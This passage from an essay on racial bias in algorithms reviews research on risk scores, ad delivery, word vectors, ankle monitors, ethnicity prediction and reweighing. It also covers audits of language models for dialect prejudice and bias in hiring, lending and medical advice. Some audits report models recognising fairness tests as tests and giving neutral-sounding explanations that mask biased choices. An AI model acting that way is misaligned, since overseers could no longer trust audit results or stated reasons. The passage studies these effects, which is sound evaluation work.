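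Benjamin could answer that the difference in murder rates results from segregation and poverty, and that locking up more people would add another injustice. That is a better argument, but it applies to how people respond to the forecast, not to the forecast itself. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis found that many aggravated assaults happened around vacant lots. According to The Markup, a housing organisation used the findings to choose sites for affordable homes, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces. History had shaped Newark's crime data as much as Oakland's, but the response in Newark was to build homes and green spaces rather than to carry out more searches.

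### Missed dangers and human judges

The legal scholar Aziz Huq raises two objections to condemning COMPAS for its false positives alone. One is that false negatives also harm Black communities. Most violent offenders live near their victims, and because the country is segregated, the victims are usually of the same race. If a score wrongly rates a dangerous Black defendant as low risk, the next victim will probably be Black. A change that reduced false positives but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 35 to 57 percent could therefore hurt the group it was meant to protect.

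In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), Huq proposes judging such tools by the net burden they place on a racial minority, weighing the crimes they prevent against the lost jobs, broken families and other harms of detention. This is a better test than any single error rate, but it doesn't necessarily favour COMPAS. ProPublica found that only 20 percent of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so. If a county jailed all of them, it would detain four people who weren't going to be violent for each one who was. Many of the other reoffenders whom a score misses commit minor offences that hardly justify months in jail.

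Huq's other objection is that human judges may do worse. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to return to court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under state law. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

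Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The researchers got around this because some judges are stricter than others and cases reach them largely by chance. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm pick additional ones to jail, until it was jailing as many people as the strict judges. They knew how every defendant the algorithm picked had behaved after release, so they could compare its results with those of the strict judges.

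"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that its algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 42 percent without more missed dates. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released failed to return to court.

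This is strong evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes, but it doesn't vindicate COMPAS, which is a different program. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS predicted new arrests no more accurately than people with no legal training who read a short description of each defendant. The New York result also depends on the algorithm making the decision, whereas courts usually show a score to a judge, who can ignore it.

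Kentucky judges often overruled the risk scores that a 2011 law required them to consider when setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that they released only slightly more defendants at first and then gradually returned to their old habits. Judges in mostly White rural counties increased their leniency more than judges elsewhere did, so White defendants benefited more. The economist Alex Albright found that when the recommendation based on the score was release without a cash payment, judges were more likely to overrule it for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants with the same score.

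In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that risk scores did influence sentences, but they found no clear evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as risky because of their age. Many people think a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old for the same crime, even if the younger one is more likely to commit another. A risk score doesn't account for that view, so the judges' leniency wasn't necessarily the result of bad predictions.

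The most direct test comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a defendant's risk score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that seeing the score didn't make cash bail decisions more accurate. Automatically following the score's recommendations would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge, and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on non-White defendants than on White ones. The Wisconsin score used only nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record, while the New York algorithm was much more detailed, so both results can be correct for the tools tested.

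## Language models: names, dialects and learned associations

Language models learn from almost anything people have written, including news stories, novels and insults on forums, whereas risk scores learn from arrest records. Even when a text never mentions race, a name or a turn of phrase can suggest it. Benjamin opens her book with names. In *The New Jim Code*, she describes a class exercise in which students discuss what strangers assume about them from their names, and many White students say theirs is just normal. She then discusses research on how employers, adverts and software treat names that people associate with Black or White Americans.

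### Names on job applications

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés under names such as Emily and Greg or Lakisha and Jamal. They reported in 2004 that résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks, a rate of roughly 9.7 percent against 6.5 percent. Benjamin adds that the advantage was worth as much as eight years of work experience, and that it persisted among employers whose adverts promised equal opportunity.

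In a much larger experiment published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a smaller gap. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Black-sounding names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives 1.6 points for a comparison within the same employer and type of job. White-sounding names got about 9 percent more replies, compared with 50 percent more in the earlier experiment. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies.

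The later experiment covered only very large companies, which may have stricter hiring procedures, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that employers have become fairer. A review of more than 140 experiments in 30 countries, which Keita and colleagues cite, found that hiring discrimination had changed little over time. A name also can't completely separate race from class, because an employer who ignores Lakisha may be guessing at her education and family income as well as her race. This is consistent with Benjamin's description of names as racialised, gendered and classed all at once.

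### Adverts that suggested an arrest

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and saw an advert falsely implying that she had a criminal record. She then searched for more than 2,000 real people's names and published the results in 2013. On one of the two websites she tested, names given mostly to Black babies were 25 percent more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest. The adverts came from a company that sold public records, and they appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

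Google let advertisers submit several versions of an advert and showed the more popular ones more often. Suppose it shows two headlines 1,000 times each to people searching for Black-sounding names, and 12 people click on "Arrested?" while 10 click on "Found". Without anyone writing a rule about race, the system starts to favour the first headline and soon shows it to many people who would never have clicked on it.

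According to an account Benjamin quotes, Google's system learned the racist preferences of some users and fed them back to everyone. Sweeney offered this only as a possible explanation. She couldn't see the click records, so she couldn't rule out that the advertiser had supplied different wording for different names. Google and the advertiser both denied racial profiling.

### How a program learns that a name is unpleasant

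Benjamin's third example comes from a Princeton team led by Aylin Caliskan. In 2017 the team tested a program that represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. The program starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until words that appear near similar words have similar vectors. For example, "doctor" and "nurse" both appear near "hospital", so their vectors end up close together, even though the program is not given a definition of "hospital". According to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), the vectors came from 840 billion words of text.

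The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Caliskan's team adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair names with pleasant and unpleasant words. As *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains, the psychologists' version relies on reaction times. A program has none, so the adapted version gives each name w a score based on cosines:

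s(w) = mean cosine of w with the pleasant words − mean cosine of w with the unpleasant words

Here is the calculation with four names, four words and invented cosines:

| | love | peace | filth | crash | s(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 |
| Greg | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09 |
| Lakisha | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 − 0.11 = 0.01 |
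| Jamal | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 − 0.14 = −0.01 |

The White-sounding names average 0.12 and the Black-sounding names average 0, so the gap is 0.12. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.074, gives an effect size of 1.6.

To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researcher regroups the names in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large. There are six ways to split four names into a first and a second pair, and only one gives a gap of 0.12. Chance alone would produce this result one time in six, which is far too often for the result to be convincing. Caliskan's team used dozens of names and words. They found an effect size of 1.41 with names from the psychological test and 1.50 with names from the 2004 résumé experiment, and chance was a very unlikely explanation for either. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018)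 reported the same result with a larger set of words about emotions.

The same method rated flowers as more pleasant than insects, and it linked occupations with women roughly in line with how many women worked in them. The program learns tastes, facts and prejudices in the same way. Even accurate text can contribute to an ugly association. If local newspapers mention people called Jamal mainly in crime reports, the name's vector will move towards "murder".

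*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test combines explicit and implicit bias, because the text contains both deliberate insults and habits the writers may not have noticed. Calling the result the program's "implicit bias" is therefore misleading.

Besides, a learned association can affect who gets a job only if a system uses it to make decisions. In *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, which applies Benjamin's argument to language technology, Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023) distinguish "intrinsic" bias, meaning stereotypes that a model learns from text, from "extrinsic" bias in what the model does for different people. Caliskan's team found intrinsic bias, but finding extrinsic bias requires giving the model a task.

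### Dialect and covert prejudice

Large language models first learn to predict text. People then compare or rate their answers, and developers adjust the models to give more of the answers that people preferred. This second stage, called training with human feedback, discourages open racism.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether language models show racial prejudice even when race isn't mentioned. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. Each tweet had a translation into standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

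The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" has a probability of 2 percent after the dialect version and 1 percent after the translation, the model associates laziness with the dialect. They got similar results with unrelated tweets in the two kinds of English, a comparison that is less controlled but closer to real life.

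The 12 models the researchers tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated the dialect with traits such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". These associations were more negative than any views about African Americans recorded in a series of surveys since 1933. When the researchers asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, it gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

The dialect also affected simulated decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard instead of professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7 percent of the time when the defendant used the dialect and 62.1 percent when the defendant used standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7 percent of the time for dialect speakers and 22.8 percent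 for standard English speakers.

These figures show that grammar alone can change a model's judgment. They can't be used to predict how many people a real system would harm, because courts don't decide cases based on a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard English couldn't adequately explain the results.

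To see what human feedback changes, they compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with it. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging speakers by dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open stereotypes improved significantly, while the small change in the covert ones could easily have been chance. The gap between the two rows grew from 1.37 to 2.08, so Hofmann and colleagues say that human feedback made the discrepancy worse. But it grew because the model's open answers improved, not because its covert prejudice deepened. A company that checks only the open answers could wrongly think it has solved the problem.

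This is probably because people who rate answers easily recognise a racial insult, whereas standard feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. However, the comparison used one pair of models and nine prompts, and could have missed a modest reduction in the covert stereotypes.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on the same pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When they rated the tweets separately, the standard English versions were rated more favorably on nearly every trait, but most of the differences were small or moderate. The differences generally grew when the models saw both versions together. This matters for hiring because employers often want candidates ranked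 against each other rather than judged separately.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the dialect often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models were more positive when asked openly about African Americans. The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because asking for an opinion of African Americans invites a careful answer, while labelling a sentence's dialect may just make the model give more weight to the grammar.

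### Newer models and résumés

Audits of résumé screening have produced different results. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real job adverts. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a White-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. Acting as a hiring manager, the model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the employer should phone the candidate.

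The oldest model, GPT-3.5 from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94 percent of the 24,024 pairs. It chose only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. That gap of 2.1 percentage points is about the same as the gap among human employers in the 2022 experiment.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results were weak and might be due to chance, given how many models were tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.1 points in favour of White-sounding names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black-sounding names in 2024, and had almost disappeared in a 2026 model.

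Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in human-feedback training and similar methods caused the reversal. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 also had human-feedback training, so such training doesn't automatically reverse the gap. The study included only one model from 2023, which makes it hard to tell whether the difference is between generations or peculiar to GPT-3.5.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, September 2026) supports the idea that the old bias has largely gone from this kind of task. It tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. None of its 36 comparisons between White-sounding names and names from other groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted candidates with Black-sounding names 0.2 percentage points less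 often, with a margin of error from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. That rules out a gap as large as the one in human hiring, at least for these applications and instructions.

Other hiring audits have found sizeable gaps in favour of Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found very little bias when they used simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture taken from the careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. Whenever a racial gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones.

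One cause may be that descriptions of company culture often praise diversity. The models gave neutral-sounding explanations for their choices, so an employer who read those explanations would have found nothing wrong.

### One model, opposite results

Several of these audits tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that anyone can download. If racial bias were a fixed property of a model, their results for Llama should roughly agree.

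| Task | What suggested race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening résumés (Gao and colleagues) | Name | Black-sounding names favoured by 3 points |
| Rating tweets (Kondapally and colleagues) | Dialect | African American English rated worse on most traits |
| Assessing mortgages | Share of minority residents in the area | Up to 21 points more refusals in minority areas |

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report the mortgage figure in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took real applications from mostly Black, mostly Hispanic or heavily Asian neighbourhoods in five states and copied each one, changing only the neighbourhood details to those of a mostly White area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Llama refused 54.7 percent of the original applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0 percent of the copies. Two of the other three small models they tested also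 refused applications from minority areas more often.

The fourth model, from the French company Mistral, made almost the same decisions for both versions. But when it refused both, it tended to list more reasons for refusing the one from the minority area. That gives the applicant more to fix before reapplying, a disadvantage that an audit counting only refusals would have missed.

Real lenders had already refused all of these applications, so the rates don't apply to ordinary borrowers. The prompt also stated the percentage of minority residents, a more direct hint about race than the postcodes in the earlier loan example. A lender could leave that figure out, but telling the models to ignore it didn't reliably narrow the gap, and in some cases the gap grew.

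A name that helps someone when an employer uses Llama could therefore put the same person at a disadvantage when a bank uses it. A company that wants to know whether a model is fair has to test it on the task it will be used for.

### Why audits disagree

How a study signals the user's race makes a large difference to its conclusions. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They indicated that the user was Black or White with a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or a question rewritten in African American English.

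They then measured how each signal changed a model's answers from one question to the next. The changes were almost identical for Black and White users when the type of signal was the same (a correlation of 0.98), but much less alike for users of the same race when the types differed (0.66). Names produced hardly any average gap between Black and White users, but dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

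One explanation is that each signal carries information besides race. A sentence in dialect has different grammar, and an earlier conversation covers particular topics. Signals also differ in how clearly they indicate race. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, changing names, pronouns and memberships to suggest a man or woman from one of six ethnic groups. In a sample they checked, models identified the Black versions almost every time but the White versions only 8 percent of the time, usually answering that they couldn't tell. Comparing "Black" and "White" versions was therefore closer to comparing a candidate whose race was indicated with one whose race was not, much like the "normal" names of Benjamin's students. In this audit, the models consistently estimated higher salaries for men, while differences by race varied from model to model.

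Results also depend on the form of the question. Vohra and Ravikiran gave their five models four identical applications with different names and allowed ties, and the models always ranked them equal. The models also ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby. When asked later what the request was for, the models usually called it a test of fairness or bias. A perfect result on such an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat real applicants.

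To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by mixing strong and weak applications, but they still found no significant racial gap. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any difference in name. But they used short, plain instructions, so their result doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, who found gaps only after adding details about the employer.

An audit can also miss bias by measuring the wrong output. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The facts in the summaries hardly changed, but the words of praise or doubt shifted slightly, mostly in the most extreme summaries. When another model used these summaries to make hiring decisions, the decisions became less stable but did not consistently favour one group. The average gap between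 groups can therefore be zero even when many candidates' chances change with their name.

The opposite mistake is to see bias in random variation. Language models often answer the same question differently when asked again. In one experiment with a medical system, identical requests led to different actions 8.7 percent of the time, and 17.9 percent of the time for a task involving controlled drugs. If changing a patient's race alters 9 percent of the answers, race may have had no effect.

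That experiment is one reason Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured ordinary variation before looking for bias. They had good reason to expect bias, because American doctors give Black patients less treatment for pain than White patients, and models learn from text in which such attitudes appear. They tested 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain, changing only the stated race and sex or the name. The larger of their two studies made 1,386 comparisons, of which about 69 would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent standard even if race and sex had no effect. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant differences in that study.

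The result is much stronger for pain than for drugs. Pain ratings differed between groups by less than one point on a ten-point scale. For opioids, the smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to patients. The choice of model and its settings made an even larger difference, with the same White male patient receiving the high dose in anywhere from 6 to 93 percent of responses.

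### Did smarter machines become more racist?

In 2019, Benjamin predicted that machines were likely to become more racist as they learned to think more like humans, because of the prejudice and inequality in their training data. She thought people could avoid this by addressing how racism shapes both the social and technical sides of design.

Some of the evidence fits Benjamin's prediction well. The 2017 word vectors associated Black-sounding names with unpleasant words, and GPT-3.5 later reproduced the human gap in callbacks. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models processed African American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is close to what Benjamin expected, but the larger models also showed less prejudice when the researchers explicitly mentioned African Americans.

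Benjamin's prediction has mostly failed for names on résumés. As models became far more capable after 2023, the preference for White-sounding names disappeared or reversed. This is probably because companies now also train models to give answers that people approve of, rather than only to write as people do, and many people who are biased in practice would disapprove of bias if they saw it written down. Benjamin treated thinking like a human as a single thing, but a model can learn how people behave and how they believe they should behave from different stages of training.

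Whether the reversal counts as progress depends on why bias is wrong. Gao and colleagues think a screening tool should treat everyone equally, so they object to a preference for either group. Benjamin judges technology by whether it maintains racial inequality, which a small preference for Black applicants doesn't obviously do. But an unexplained preference is a poor way to make up for past discrimination, because nobody chose its size and it may not last.

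Benjamin could reply that her condition was met, because companies did take action. But that would make her prediction almost impossible to refute, since growing bias would confirm it and any decline could be credited to somebody having addressed the problem. Her condition also required more than companies appear to have done. They adjusted their models without removing racism from the society that produced the data. Elsafoury and Abercrombie went further than Benjamin and argued that the only way to fix bias in language technology is to address the social problems behind it. The résumé audits are evidence against that claim, because hiring discrimination persists among people while the same gap has closed in many models.

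A better defence of Benjamin is that companies fix what auditors usually check. Researchers have tested language models with Black- and White-sounding names for years. They have paid less attention to dialect and neighbourhood, where some of the clearest disadvantages for Black people remain. This would also fit her view that fixing one fault leaves a company free to produce others like it. But the strongest evidence about dialect and mortgages comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, most of them small, so it can't show that the best current models have the same faults.

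A direct test would ask each new model the same questions about names, dialects and neighbourhoods before and after its human-feedback training. It would show how much prejudice a more capable model learns from text, and how much of it the later training removes. Outside researchers generally can't run this test on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the versions from before human-feedback training.

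## Attempts to remove bias, and the racial categories they need

Human-feedback training, which made language models more careful about race, is one of many technical attempts to correct bias. Benjamin is wary of such attempts. In *The New Jim Code* she attributes technological benevolence, her term for fixes that backfire, to designers' narrow definitions of fairness. In a talk reported by the University of Rhode Island, she said that quick fixes often end up "hiding or papering over" social inequities.

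To show that a fix made things worse, you have to compare it with what it replaced. In *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice*, the last chapter of her book, Benjamin (2019) admits she is "more interested in connections rather than in comparisons". Looking for connections is a good way to notice patterns, but three of her main examples (ankle monitors, hiring software and ethnicity prediction) can't be judged without a comparison.

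### Ankle monitors

Electronic monitoring is meant to be kinder than jail and much cheaper. Promise, a tracking app that the rapper Jay-Z invested in, could charge a county $17 a day for each person, while a jail cell could cost up to $200. Benjamin concedes that constant surveillance is "arguably better than jail", but objects that it makes it easier to lock people up again for technical violations, which are breaches of release rules that aren't necessarily crimes. Promise later moved into payment plans for overdue utility bills, but courts have continued to use ankle monitors.

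The best evidence on whether monitors help comes from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Rivera (2022), in *Release, Detain, or Surveil?*, studied defendants awaiting trial between July 2013 and 2015. Monitoring there meant a radio bracelet and house arrest, with permission to go out only at approved times. A single judge handled all the cases at the main bond court on any given day, and seven judges took turns on an irregular schedule. Which judge a defendant got was therefore largely luck, and some judges used monitors more readily than others. This let Rivera estimate what monitoring did to similar people:

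| | Compared with jail | Compared with release without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates | More | Fewer |
| New cases before trial | More, mainly for minor crimes and broken bond conditions | More for broken conditions, slightly fewer for minor crimes, no change for serious ones |
| Later outcomes | Less chance of imprisonment, and less costly reoffending or no change | Mixed, but slightly worse for most defendants |

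Even under very generous assumptions, monitoring prevented less than $10,000 worth of crime for the average defendant compared with release without monitoring, and it may have prevented none. Rivera concludes that monitoring is probably an adequate substitute for jail, but that its benefits may not justify using it on people a judge would otherwise release.

So the effect of monitors depends on who wears them. Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler (2024) report in *People on Electronic Monitoring*, published by the Vera Institute of Justice, that US immigration authorities were detaining about 30,000 people and monitoring more than 340,000 in November 2022. Even in August 2019, before the pandemic, the authorities were detaining only about 55,000, so most of the people they monitored in 2022 would probably not have been detained otherwise.

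The evidence is less clear for the criminal courts, where the number of people on monitors rose from about 53,000 in 2005 to 150,700 in 2021 while the number in prisons and jails fell. Some monitors may have replaced incarceration, and others may have gone to people who would otherwise have been free. A review for Cook County (2022) found that the county used monitoring far more than other justice systems did. Elsewhere, courts more often reserved it for a small share of the people under a probation officer's supervision.

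In Chicago, Black people made up 74 percent of those on monitors in 2021 but 23 percent of residents. These figures don't show whether monitoring widened the racial gap, because Black people were also heavily overrepresented in the county's jail. Monitoring would widen the gap if judges put monitors on Black defendants in cases where they would have released White defendants without them. Zhang and colleagues cite defence lawyers who said their non-White clients often got stricter conditions, but a comparison of similar cases would be stronger evidence.

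Even determined critics of electronic monitoring agree that it can be better than jail. Segal and Johnson, in *Statement on State’s Attorney Burke’s New Policy Regarding Pretrial Electronic Monitoring*, write that it replicates many of the harms of jail but lets people keep their jobs, go to school and care for their children. How much harm it does also depends on its rules. According to Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring*, Illinois has since guaranteed people time for essential errands, required a review every 60 days and made it harder to charge someone with escape. These changes didn't require a different bracelet, and they address some of the main harms that Rivera measured.

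### Hiring software

Vendors of hiring software promise that it will treat every candidate alike. *The New Jim Code* describes how complaints about prejudiced managers create demand for such products, and how companies then present cost-cutting as a way to reduce bias. Benjamin also cites a report on firms that check applicants' criminal records. The report estimated that employers using these firms could shut out 65 million Americans. She worries that an employer who relies on such a check won't consider the circumstances of an arrest.

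A failed Amazon project supports her suspicion. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built a program to rate résumés, using ten years of past applications, most of them from men. The program marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers removed that penalty but couldn't be sure the program wouldn't penalize women in other ways, and Amazon abandoned the project. The case shows how software can learn a past imbalance, but it concerned sex rather than race, and it doesn't show that the program was worse than Amazon's recruiters.

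The economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman compared two screening programs using applications to a large American company. The first, an ordinary program, favoured people who resembled past successful candidates. The applicants it picked were more likely to get the job than those chosen by the company's own screeners, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. The second program gave extra credit to kinds of applicants about whom it had little information, so that it could learn how they performed. It chose better candidates than the human screeners did, and a more diverse group.

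Two programs using the same company's records therefore had opposite effects on diversity. Automation can make hiring more unequal, as Benjamin warns, but it doesn't have to. The résumé audits of recent language models also support this conclusion.

### Guessing ethnicity from a name

Benjamin's third example is a company she calls Diversity, Inc., which helps businesses aim their marketing at ethnic groups. It sorts people into more than 150 ethnicities and will "build" a new one for a customer who needs it. It promises people recognition, through products and adverts made for them instead of for a White majority.

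Ethnic Technologies, a firm in the same business, uses both names and neighbourhoods to predict ethnicity. In *A Linguist Who Cracks the Code in Names to Predict Ethnicity*, the head of its software team gave Garfinkel the example of a hypothetical woman in Miami called Yeimary Moran. The letters "eimary" suggest a Hispanic first name, but Moran could be Irish or Hispanic. The software labels her Hispanic because her neighbourhood has more Hispanic than Irish residents.

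Researchers use a similar method to estimate race from surnames and addresses. Suppose 60 percent of Americans called Moran are White, 30 percent are Hispanic and 10 percent belong to other groups. Suppose also that a Hispanic American is ten times as likely as anyone else to live in a particular neighbourhood. Multiplying the Hispanic share by ten gives 300, compared with 60 for White and 10 for the others. The probability that a Moran who lives there is Hispanic is therefore 300 out of 370, or 81 percent.

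The firm says its software is over 90 percent accurate for most ethnicities. Even so, more than half of the people it labels as members of a small group could be mislabelled. In a town of 10,000 people with 500 members of the group, software that recognises 90 percent of them and mislabels 5 percent of everyone else would list 450 members and 475 non-members.

Such mistakes matter little to a cosmetics company. Benjamin worries more about filtered housing adverts and unequal prices, such as a test preparation course that cost more in areas with many Asian residents. But a company can set prices by postcode without knowing anyone's ethnicity, so that case is not evidence against firms that guess their customers' ethnicity.

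Guessing ethnicity can also expose discrimination. American car lenders generally may not ask borrowers their race, so the federal consumer finance regulator estimated it from surnames and addresses. It concluded that the lender Ally had allowed dealers to charge Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers more, and Ally agreed in 2013 to pay $98 million. The industry objected that the method exaggerated the gap, which is possible, since it gave only the probability of each borrower's race. But the regulator couldn't have looked for a gap without some such estimate.

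Of Benjamin's three examples, monitoring has the strongest evidence of harm, but only when it replaces release without monitoring. She identifies a plausible danger in ethnicity prediction but doesn't show that the software made existing inequality worse.

### Why deleting race doesn't work

The most obvious way to stop a program from discriminating is to delete race from its data. This feels fair because the program then applies the same rule to everybody. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (Watson-Daniels, 2024) connects that intuition with the colour-blind racism that Bonilla-Silva described. The effect of deleting race is easy to check, whatever the motive.

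Suppose a company has records of 1,000 equally qualified applicants, and a prejudiced manager hired 20 percent of the Black ones and 40 percent of the White ones. Most Black applicants live in Eastside and most White applicants in Westside:

| | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black, Eastside | 320 | 64 |
| White, Eastside | 60 | 24 |
| Black, Westside | 80 | 16 |
| White, Westside | 540 | 216 |

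The company deletes race and trains a program on the district alone. The manager hired 88 of 380 people from Eastside, or 23 percent, and 232 of 620 from Westside, or 37 percent. The program learns these two rates and gives each applicant the rate for their district as a score. Black applicants now have an average score of 26 percent and White applicants 36 percent, so deleting race has only halved the gap. White applicants from Eastside are now worse off, because the program scores them at 23 percent although the manager hired 40 percent of them.

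If the company also deleted the district, first names, schools and hobbies could still suggest race, and several weak clues together can be as revealing as one strong clue. Some of these details also have legitimate uses. An address, for instance, may show whether someone can get to a night shift.

People also look for substitutes when they lose a piece of information. The economists Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after "ban the box" laws, which barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Among the employers who had to remove the question, White applicants' advantage in callbacks grew from 7 to 43 percent. Some employers probably began to use race to guess who had a record. The laws were meant partly to help Black applicants, so this is a clearer case of a well-meant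 reform backfiring than any of Benjamin's three cases.

### Correcting the training data

Another approach uses race to find and correct the imbalance. In a method called reweighing, which the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed, the program pays more attention to some past cases than to others. It works like this for the company above:

1. Work out the overall hiring rate. The manager hired 320 of 1,000 applicants, or 32 percent.
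2. Work out how many people in each group the manager would have hired at that rate. The answer is 128 of the 400 Black applicants and 192 of the 600 White applicants.
3. Divide these expected numbers by the actual ones to get a weight for each kind of case, and do the same for rejections.
4. Train the program so that each case counts in proportion to its weight.

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
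|---|---|---|---|
| Black, hired | 80 | 128 | 1.60 |
| Black, rejected | 320 | 272 | 0.85 |
| White, hired | 240 | 192 | 0.80 |
| White, rejected | 360 | 408 | 1.13 |

A mistake about a hired Black applicant now counts twice as much as a mistake about a hired White applicant. In the weighted records, the hiring rate is 32 percent for both races and in both districts. The districts match because, in this example, their hiring rates differed only because of race. Preferring Westside therefore would not reduce the program's weighted errors.

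Reweighing requires the race of everyone in the training data, but the finished program doesn't need the race of new applicants. Another method sets a separate passing score for each racial group, so it needs every new applicant's race. This method is more direct, but it means openly treating applicants with the same score differently because of their race.

Neither method can determine what the right hiring rates would have been. In the example, the applicants were assumed to be equally qualified. If a city's schools had left one group with fewer qualifications, equal rates would correct for the effects of the schools as well as the manager's bias. An employer might have good reasons to do that, but it is a decision about justice. Goals can also conflict, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Reweighing also can't supply information missing from the records, such as how well the rejected applicants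 would have done the job.

### Race as a fixed attribute

In these calculations, race is a single, fixed entry in a table. Alex Hanna, Emily Denton and colleagues objected to this in 2020, pointing out that race has several dimensions, including how people identify themselves, how strangers see them and what appears on official forms. These don't always agree, and they matter in different situations. For example, skin tone affects how a camera captures someone, while employers react to the race they perceive.

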